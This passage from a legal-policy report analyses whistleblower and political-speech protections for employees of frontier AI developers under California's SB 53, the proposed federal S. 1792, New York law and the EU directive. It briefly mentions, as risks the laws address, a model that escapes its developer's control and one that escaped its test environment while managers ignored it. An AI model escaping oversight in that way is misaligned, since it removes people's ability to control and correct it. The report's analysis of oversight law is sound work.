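The link between the report and the firing is often the hardest part to prove, so SB 53 and the main federal proposal both split the burden of proof. The engineer has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, meaning it played some part in the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. Under SB 53, the company's reasons must also be legitimate and independent of the report.

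This rule would help a critic whose employer cites a minor breach of confidentiality, because the company would struggle to prove its case without showing how it had treated other people who committed the same breach.

### What SB 53 covers

SB 53's whistleblower clauses took effect in January 2026 and apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text that the California Legislature passed defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who works on training speed and happens to see an alarming result.

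A covered employee may report two things. One is that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules. The other is that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

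- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that harmed hundreds of vulnerable users one at a time would fall outside this definition. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin (2025) objects in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that such activity can still be dangerous, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

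The law lets covered employees report a danger resulting from a risk, so they can report it before harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, reported that the law protects nobody who raises a concern that early. The confusion probably comes from the term "critical safety incident", which mostly refers to events that have already hurt someone, but which the law uses only to determine which employees it covers. The statute requires reasonable cause to believe, which is less than proof. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the same outlet that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage would follow, and the lower standard may not reassure an employee who is deciding whether to risk a career.

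Under SB 53, an employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Luskin points out that the law doesn't specify whether it means California's attorney general or the U.S. attorney general, or whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. Journalists, state legislators and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the law would probably not protect the messages to METR that Tomek Korbak says led OpenAI to fire him in October 2026.

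#### Gag rules and the internal channel

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. The text does not ban agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly, although two lawyers who represent whistleblowers say otherwise in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). If OpenAI still used its old exit agreement, the company could not use it to stop a covered employee from contacting the attorney general, but these clauses would not stop the company from forbidding public criticism.

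Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year.

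#### What a court can do

A covered employee who sues can ask for an injunction, a court order that could keep the employee in the job during the case. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the order stays in force if the company appeals. The law is unusually direct in requiring the judge, when deciding on temporary relief, to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, who may stay silent if a colleague is punished.

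The law allows a successful employee to recover legal fees but doesn't mention back pay or damages, an omission that Luskin and the lawyers in Bloomberg Government both criticise. However, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a guide for employers by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says employees can seek damages. Courts may have to decide whether they can. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million apply to breaches of its transparency rules, such as failing to report an incident, but not to retaliation.

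Even so, the clauses may already be making companies more careful. Greenberg Traurig recommends that they review all discipline of covered employees to make sure it isn't retaliatory.

From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports. These summaries will be the first official evidence of whether employees use the law. A low number of reports could mean that employees see few dangers or that they don't trust the reporting channel.

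### How the bill narrowed in September 2025

An early version of SB 53 protected every employee of a covered developer, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The final version protects a much narrower group, but it has a lower threshold for harm than the early version, which required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The San Francisco Public Press compared successive drafts and found that the main changes came between 2 and 5 September, days before the legislature voted. Contractors, board members and most ordinary employees lost the special protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, were no longer covered. The amended bill also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

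Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the narrower definition. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's office to consider the harm that protected insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Wiener said he couldn't remember the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. A spokesperson confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee withheld its records of direct communications with Wiener. This evidence supports the claim that companies wanted fewer protected insiders, but it doesn't show which company asked for which wording.

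TechNet publicly opposed including any special whistleblower rules in SB 53. In a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group, it argued that the bill "rewrites California's already robust whistleblower protections for just one industry". The groups also wanted a clear line between what employees could and couldn't report. They wrote that researchers working on new technology often disagree about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective phrase.

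Gandhi defended the final text as a compromise. He argued that if the protections covered too many people, more might use them unfairly against companies, which also had a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets. He made this concession even though OpenAI had subpoenaed his group the month before the amendments. Wiener stressed that the law protects people who report a dangerous practice even when the practice is legal, and called this a "very bold new step".

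Gandhi's argument explains the limits on who may receive a report better than the limits on which employees are protected. A report to the attorney general is exempt from California's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing it on. An engineer outside the safety team who reports this way exposes the company to little more risk than a safety researcher does. The narrower definition of a protected employee does reduce the number of people who could threaten to bring a whistleblower claim in an ordinary employment dispute, which may have been employers' main concern.

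### The older laws in California and New York, and the EU's rules

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, still covers employees outside SB 53's definition. It protects workers in every industry who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of law. SB 53 explicitly preserves this right for them.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which matters more than the law's critics often acknowledge. Suppose a company's framework promises to test every model for biological weapons risks and the company skips the test. Keeping that promise used to be voluntary, but breaking it now violates state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it. If the company runs the test as promised and releases a dangerous model anyway, it may not have broken the law, and an engineer outside the safety team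 who reported the danger would then have much weaker protection.

That engineer might also sue under the common law, the rules judges have developed through past cases. California courts let employees sue over firings that violate public policy, and Luskin argues that AI workers there can bring such a suit without meeting SB 53's thresholds.

The trade groups argued that federal law, through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, already protected people who reported dangers to public health, but they appear to have been mistaken. Congress passed the act after the Enron scandal, and Bloomberg Government describes it as covering employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. It could protect an engineer who reported that a company had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not one who reported only that the model was dangerous.

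New York already protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it breaks a law. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception, because most states protect only reports of illegal acts. Wiener's claim to have broken new ground is therefore too strong. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had its own protections for employees and contractors, with fines of $10,000 per violation. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state will instead rely on its existing law. That may be better for many employees, because the existing law has no threshold of 50 casualties.

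The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered at work, the employer has to prove that the report wasn't the reason. The directive protects reports of broken rules, but ignoring a danger may itself break the rules, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it is most useful to staff who work in Europe.

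| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Is a legal danger enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of SB 53 | Yes, above the threshold |
| California's general law | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | No |
| New York's general law | Employees in any industry | Violations of law and dangers to the public | Yes |
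| EU directive | Employees, contractors and some others | Breaches of EU rules, including the AI Act | Not by itself |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses and dangers the company mishandles | Yes |

### The federal proposals

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager.

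Congress has often written whistleblower laws for a single industry. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites earlier laws for nuclear energy and airlines. Senator Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor of the AI bill, argued that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators or the public do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

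Under the bill, someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department took more than 180 days to decide, the person could go to a federal court and ask for a jury. A successful whistleblower would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

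The bill covers violations of federal law and lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. It also covers a company's failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers this danger provision the bill's most important feature, because an employee would not have to identify a broken law. The standard is also much lower than that of California's SB 53, which requires a risk to more than 50 people. Federal employees have worked under similar wording for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying it have not required a catastrophe. A model that could put ten people in hospital might qualify.

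Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could cite almost any response as a defence. For example, if a company learned that its model could help to design a pathogen and added a weak filter, an employee who reported the danger might have to argue over whether the filter was adequate. The bill reduces this problem by protecting anyone who reasonably believes the response was inadequate, even if a court later disagrees. But nobody knows how judges would interpret the phrase, and that uncertainty could deter employees from being the first to rely on the protection.

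#### Where the proposals stand

S. 1792 has made little progress as a separate bill. In May 2026, the legislative tracking site BillTrack50 still listed its referral to a Senate committee a year earlier as the last action. In June, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August that this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. The House and Senate would still both have to accept the amendment before it could become law.

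The Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections, but its sponsors released it only as a discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). These protections can become law only if another bill, such as the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, includes them.

Even groups that want strict AI laws have not made protecting whistleblowers their first priority. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and others sent the Senate a letter setting out the minimum they would accept, including binding safety standards and independent audits. They mentioned whistleblower protections separately, among other measures that deserved attention.

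### What advocates would add, and what worries employers

Gitau and colleagues identify several gaps in S. 1792 that matter particularly at AI companies.

Employees of outside evaluators may have no protection from retaliation by the developers whose models they test. An evaluator often works with a developer under a partnership rather than a paid contract, so its staff are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. If one of them reported that a developer had hidden a failed test, the developer could cut off their access to its models. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

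Double back pay may also fail to make up for lost shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data suggesting that a typical Anthropic engineer earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, double back pay for one year would about match the engineer's normal income for that year, but it would not replace shares due to vest later. Courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count as lost pay, so they want the bill to include those shares explicitly.

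They would also ban contracts that discourage reporting, even if a company never enforces them. S. 1792 would let an employee ignore a gag clause when making a protected report, but employees who don't know this may still obey the clause. The Securities and Exchange Commission already prohibits companies from impeding reports to it, even if no one stayed silent as a result.

Some of their other proposals would raise the penalties for retaliation or make it easier to prove. They suggest fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison for managers who deliberately retaliate. They also want courts to presume that punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. California adopted a similar presumption in an earlier law, SB 497, but SB 53 itself doesn't contain one.

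A presumption of retaliation would help someone fired soon after raising a concern, but it would also help an employee who expected to be fired for poor work and quickly filed a report. The employer could still win by showing that the problems began earlier. Even so, employers would probably hesitate to dismiss anyone who had recently reported something. The rule is meant to have this effect, and employers dislike it for that reason.

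Protection for going public is the proposal most likely to alarm companies. Gitau and colleagues would allow public disclosure, except of classified information, if official channels had failed, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if the employee reasonably believed that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. A company could fairly object that an employee who already distrusts management will easily believe that reporting is futile. It could also argue that publicly describing how a model helps with a weapon might do more harm than releasing the model. An agency can assess such details privately, but once they are published they can't be withdrawn. If Congress allows public disclosure, it could reduce this danger by protecting people who reveal that a risk exists but not those who needlessly publish the technical details.

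### What preemption could remove

None of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December 2026 would override stronger state laws, but preemption could return in a later deal.

In December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center and other groups wrote to congressional leaders to oppose any federal override of state AI laws. Daniel Kokotajlo also signed the letter, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The signatories argued that preemption would weaken protection in three ways:

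- It would remove state safety standards, which help to define what an employee can report.
- It would leave general whistleblower laws with fewer violations to cover. The same would happen to the common-law protections that exist in 47 states.
- It would end SB 53's protection for people who report catastrophic risks that break no law.

They supported S. 1792 but refused to accept it in exchange for preemption, because a right to report violations is of little use if there are few rules to violate.

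How much protection employees would lose depends on the override's wording. The Great American AI Act's three-year override would have applied to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 53's whistleblower clauses apply only to frontier developers, so a court might well have counted them as part of such a law. The general whistleblower laws in California and New York cover every industry and would probably have survived. Under those laws, an engineer in New York would still have been protected for reporting a serious danger, while one in California would have had to identify some other law the company had broken.

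A federal law could make up for some of this. If Congress replaced state rules with national ones and also passed S. 1792, employees could report violations of the national rules. But S. 1792 doesn't cover violations of state law, so Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws to it. Without that change, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California law unless the breach also involved a danger or security lapse that the federal bill covers.

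### Why supporting a bill is rarely whistleblowing

Even if SB 53 had been in force in September 2024, it probably would not have protected the employees who asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 that month. Their letter was about future risks in general and didn't report a violation or a specific danger at a particular company. They also wrote to the governor, who is not on SB 53's list of recipients for protected reports. The letter would have faced the same difficulty under S. 1792.

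William Saunders and Kokotajlo come closer to qualifying for protection, because their own letter made specific allegations about OpenAI's conduct. S. 1792 covers former employees and forbids employers from blacklisting them. But they also wrote to state politicians, and most of their allegations were already public. Saunders's testimony to a Senate committee would have been more likely to qualify, since the bill protects disclosures to Congress about a danger that a company has mishandled.

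Many employees will combine a report with an opinion. Suppose an engineer tells a member of Congress that a model escaped its test environment, that managers ignored the problem, and that Congress should therefore pass an audit bill. S. 1792 could protect the engineer for reporting the escape, but not for recommending the bill. If the company then fired the engineer, it might say it objected only to the lobbying. It would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer for the lobbying alone. Other laws, including state laws on employees' political activity, would determine whether it could lawfully fire someone for lobbying.

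An engineer who gives the attorney general confidential details of a dangerous model may have stronger whistleblower protection than a colleague who reveals no secrets and says only that a bill should pass.

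## Employment and labour law: protection for employees who publicly back a bill

An employee who says only that a bill should pass has to rely on laws about elections, political activity and trade unions. Most of these laws long predate AI models, and how much they help depends on where the employee works.

### Why the First Amendment doesn't help

The First Amendment protects speech from the government but not from private companies. Law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2025) point out that a private employer who fires someone for backing a political candidate does not violate it. The same is true of firing someone for backing a bill.

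Most Americans also work at will, so an employer can dismiss them for any reason that the law doesn't forbid, or for none. Only Montana generally requires good cause. Elsewhere, employees dismissed for supporting a bill need a specific law or contract that forbids the dismissal, and showing that it was unfair isn't enough to win.

Roughly half of US states have laws that limit how employers can respond to employees' speech or political activity. *Private Employees' Speech and Political Activity*, by Volokh, traces these laws to early rules against employers threatening workers over their votes, which was easy before the secret ballot. In 1868, Louisiana and South Carolina extended this protection to political opinions. Volokh is unsure that such laws are wise, because companies hire people to advance their interests, not undermine them. An AI company could fairly make the same argument about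 staff who campaign against its lobbying.

### California's protection for political activity

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which protects political activity more broadly than most states do. Section 1101 of its Labor Code forbids employers to make or enforce any "rule, regulation, or policy" that stops employees from taking part in politics or tends to control their political activities. Section 1102 forbids them to influence those activities by threatening dismissal. Both sections date from 1915.

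The leading case is a 1979 lawsuit against Pacific Telephone, which had allegedly refused to employ openly gay people or anyone referred by a gay rights group. The California Supreme Court ruled that political activity extends beyond party politics to include "the espousal of a candidate or a cause", along with some effort to persuade other people. A letter urging a governor to sign a safety bill fits that definition. The court also confirmed that employees can sue for damages.

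An employee could still lose, because section 1101 refers to policies and a company might fire only one person. California's courts count an unwritten practice as a policy, but a federal judge there ruled in 2010 that a single act of retaliation was not enough. A Louisiana court interpreting similar wording reached the opposite conclusion, reasoning that firing one employee over politics shows the others both a policy and a threat. That view is more realistic about how people behave at work, but California's courts don't have to follow it.

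OpenAI has said that staff may take part in politics in a personal capacity. In such a case, the company could cite this statement as proof that it has no policy against political activity, and a fired employee could cite it as proof that they broke no rule.

A 1993 federal ruling poses a more serious threat to employees who back safety bills. The judge suggested that California's law has an unwritten exception for political activities "patently in conflict with the employer's interests". Volokh thinks the judge misread an earlier case, and noted in 2012 that no California state court had adopted the exception. If one did, a company could argue that the law does not protect employees who support a bill the company is lobbying against.

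Legal Aid at Work's *Your Workplace Rights as a Political Protester* warns that employers can usually discipline people who miss work without permission to attend a protest, and may be able to act against someone whose politics seriously disrupt the business. It also cites a California rule that protects lawful conduct outside working hours, but Volokh found that courts had read that rule as adding no new rights.

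Companies have also begun to argue that the First Amendment protects their decisions to fire people. Disney made this argument when Gina Carano, an actress it had dropped from *The Mandalorian*, sued with Elon Musk's backing. A judge refused to dismiss her case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Must Fight Musk-Backed 'Mandalorian' Actor Firing Suit* (2024). Nguyen, Haigh and Asghar, three employment lawyers, had thought an appeals court might consider the defence, but Disney and Carano settled in August 2025.

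The radio host Grant Napear was less successful. In *Grant Napear v. Bonneville International Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California considered whether the firing was itself protected speech and ruled for the employer. A broadcaster has an obvious interest in choosing who speaks for it. An AI company would find that argument much harder to make about a safety engineer, though it might succeed for a lobbyist or spokesperson.

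### New York's narrower list

Section 201-d of New York's Labor Law protects political activities only outside working hours, away from the employer's premises and without the employer's equipment. An employee who posts in support of a bill from a company laptop may therefore lose the law's protection.

*Discrimination against the engagement in certain activities* (New York State Senate, 2023) defines political activities as running for office, campaigning for a candidate, or taking part in fundraising for a candidate, a party or a political advocacy group. It doesn't mention campaigning for a bill. Another part of the text mentions legislation, but only to protect employees who refuse to attend meetings where their employer promotes its political opinions. An engineer in New York could skip a meeting where managers argued against the RAISE Act, but might have no protection for signing a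 letter in favour of it.

Pace (2023), in *Can Private Employees Be Fired for Out-of-Office Political Speech?*, considers it an open question whether the law protects only the listed activities. No court had ruled that it did. Appeals courts had allowed claims by people who said they lost their jobs over a vigil for a hate crime victim or a political argument at a restaurant, but another court held that picketing was not a protected recreational activity.

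Section 201-d also excludes activity that creates a "material conflict of interest" with the employer's trade secrets or business interests. According to Pace, the legislature added this exception after the governor objected that companies needed to be able to stop staff from working for a competitor on the side. But in the only reported decision on the exception, the court allowed the German National Tourist Office to fire someone who had translated articles by Holocaust revisionists, so the exception can cover more than second jobs.

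An AI company might argue that supporting any bill that would cost it money is a conflict of interest. If courts accepted that, the exception would remove most of the protection for employees whose politics displeased their employer. The New York Law Journal (2008) raised a narrower argument, that a company selling to a government agency might be allowed to fire an employee who campaigned against the official who runs it. Some frontier developers sell to government, so they could try this argument too.

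Employees can sue for damages under section 201-d. The state can seek a civil penalty of only $300 for a first violation and $500 for later ones, which would not deter a frontier developer.

### Federal labour law and appeals to legislators

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. The leading case on appeals to legislators is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). Workers at a Texas paper products company wanted to hand out a union newsletter on company property during their free time. One part urged workers to write to their legislators about a proposed change to the state constitution that would weaken unions. Another criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage and encouraged readers to register to vote. The company refused to let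 them distribute the newsletter, saying that those two parts had nothing to do with its relationship with the union.

The court ruled for the workers, although the company couldn't change the constitution and already paid them more than the proposed minimum wage. It held that the act covers employees' appeals to legislators to protect their "interests as employees". It added that an appeal can be too weakly connected to those interests to be covered, and left the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, to decide when that is the case.

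Most arguments for AI safety bills are about protecting the public, so they probably fall outside the act. But the bills' whistleblower clauses directly affect employees' job security. A group of engineers who asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 because it would protect them from retaliation would have had a much better claim than a group who asked him to sign it because AI might help terrorists.

Two decisions from July 2026 suggest that the NLRB would take a narrow view. In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation* (2026), agency lawyers concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two employees who organised a protest on its campus against its contracts with Israel. A related petition had included one demand about the safety of Muslim and Arab staff, but the lawyers found that demand too remote from the protest. They also rejected an argument that the contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation and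 so reduce employees' pay. They wrote that the act does not cover efforts to change a company's product or general direction. An engineer who argued that a badly tested model might ruin the company and the value of its shares would face the same objection.

Three weeks later, the NLRB held in *Whole Foods Market, Inc* (2026) that grocery workers had no right under the act to wear "Black Lives Matter" messages at work, because they had not shown that they were trying to improve their own working conditions.

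The Microsoft decision is weaker than it looks as a precedent for punishing people who sign letters. It was legal advice to a regional office, not a ruling by the board. The organisers had also ignored repeated instructions to move the protest off company property. Microsoft had taken no action against the complaining employee for helping to launch the campaign or distributing its petition.

The law could also change. Under a 2024 board decision, employees can keep their protection if improving working conditions is one of their goals, even if it is not the main one. The NLRB's general counsel wants the board to overturn that decision. The board gained a fourth member in August, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Practical NLRB Advisor Issue 31*, and by tradition needs three votes to overturn a precedent. A lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections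 for Political Protest* said a board under another administration could reach a different conclusion about protests like the one at Microsoft.

#### Supervisors, disloyalty and secrets

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. Many of the best-known dissenters at AI companies lead teams, so it may not protect them.

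Employees can also lose protection by attacking their employer's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the firing of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets that mocked the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An AI engineer is therefore much safer saying "support this bill because it protects us when we report dangers" than "don't buy our model".

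Courts may tolerate safety complaints more than other criticism of an employer. Volokh describes a federal case under a Colorado law that protects lawful activity outside work. An airline employee had written to a newspaper complaining about poor customer service and the treatment of staff. The judge ruled that the letter breached a duty of loyalty, but that public complaints about safety would not have. The decision doesn't bind courts in California or New York, but a lawyer for an AI safety researcher would cite it.

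Confidentiality is a firmer limit on this protection. Barnes & Thornburg's *Loosening the Reins* describes a March 2026 NLRB memo about an employee whose social media post included a password-protected link to a meeting where staff had discussed sensitive business information. The agency's lawyers concluded that the post had lost the act's protection and the employer could fire the employee.

### One engineer, four acts

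Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests a frontier developer's models for dangerous abilities and supervises nobody. The company is lobbying against a state bill that would require outside audits. Over a weekend, on a home computer, the engineer:

- signs a public letter asking the governor to sign the bill
- posts online that the company's lobbyists are misleading legislators
- donates $1,000 to the state senator who wrote the bill and is running for Congress
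- emails another state legislator an internal result showing that an unreleased model gave expert help with a pathogen

Two weeks later the company fires the engineer.

The donation has the strongest protection. Supporting a candidate is political activity under any reading of California's law, and New York's law would probably cover the donation too. A federal civil rights law from 1871 may also apply because the senator is running for federal office. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Law (Sometimes) Restricting Private Employers from Firing Employees* explains that the law may apply in some parts of the country if at least two people took part in the decision to fire.

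California law probably protects the letter too, since supporting a bill is espousing a cause. The company's best reply would be that it fired one person and had no policy against such letters. Federal labour law would add little protection unless the letter also dealt with working conditions, such as safeguards against retaliation. The engineer's position would be much less certain in New York.

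It is unclear whether the law protects the post about lobbyists. The post is part of a political campaign, so sections 1101 and 1102 should cover it, but it also attacks the employer's honesty. A judge who accepted the exception for conflicts with the employer's interests would probably apply it to this post first. The engineer would be safer criticising the company's argument about a particular clause than accusing named colleagues of lying. Federal labour law is unlikely to help, because a company's lobbying usually concerns its general direction rather than its employees' working conditions.

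The email to the legislator is probably unprotected. Supporting a bill doesn't give anyone a right to disclose confidential results, and SB 53 doesn't protect reports to state legislators, though it would probably have protected the engineer if they had sent the same result to California's attorney general.

If the result showed that the company had broken its own published safety framework, the engineer might have an argument under California's general whistleblower law. But that law protects reports to government agencies and evidence given to a public body holding an inquiry, and an email to one legislator might not qualify as either. Federal trade secret law protects people from being sued for confidentially giving a trade secret to a government official, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who sent the result to win a vote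 for the bill would struggle to meet that condition.

That email also endangers the other three claims. The company would say that it fired the engineer for disclosing the test result, which might be true. The engineer would then have to show that politics was the real reason. The presumption of retaliation in California's SB 497 may apply to political activity as well as whistleblowing, but the company could rebut it by producing the email and showing that it had fired other people for similar disclosures.

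### When the pressure comes from someone else

Employment law would give the engineer no claim against an investor, a super PAC or a White House adviser who attacked them for supporting the bill, because none of these is the engineer's employer.

The engineer could sue for defamation if someone published a false statement of fact that damaged their reputation. Calling the engineer a "doomer" is an opinion, and a true statement about who funds them isn't defamatory, but a false claim that Musk had paid them to sign the letter might be. Courts may treat people who join a public fight over a bill as public figures on that subject. The engineer would then have to prove that the speaker knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth, which is difficult.

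California lets people who are sued over their speech on a public issue ask for an early dismissal, and if the court grants it, the person who sued usually has to pay their legal costs. This would discourage the engineer from bringing a weak case against a critic, but it would help the engineer if the company sued over the post about its lobbyists.

The First Amendment does offer some protection against pressure from government officials. Officials may criticise a company or its staff, as David Sacks did. But in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that they may not coerce private businesses into punishing speech the government dislikes. If an official threatened to cancel a company's contracts unless it fired the engineer, the engineer might have a claim against that official.

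A lost job offer is harder to challenge than a firing, even where the law covers both. New York's law expressly forbids refusing to hire someone for protected political activities, and the California Supreme Court has read its state's law to cover hiring too. But rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, and a company can usually point to a better-qualified candidate. California also forbids employers from misrepresenting former employees to keep them from getting a job, although a truthful bad reference is lawful. None of these rules applies to a foundation that drops a researcher's grant.

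Subpoenas are also outside employment law when they come from a company that doesn't employ the recipient, as OpenAI's did in 2025. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel (quash) or narrow the subpoena. In federal court, the judge must do so if the subpoena would impose an undue burden, and can make the company pay the recipient's legal costs if the company didn't take reasonable steps to avoid that burden. A judge can also limit who sees the documents, which would matter to an employee who feared that evidence collected for a lawsuit would reach a company's managers or lobbyists.

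A group like Encode could also resist a demand for its private discussions of a bill by citing a 2010 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. The court let the sponsors of a state ballot measure withhold some internal campaign messages from their opponents in a lawsuit, because handing them over could discourage people from campaigning together. An employee who had secretly advised the group would be less protected, because the subpoena would go to the group and the employee might not learn of it in time to object.
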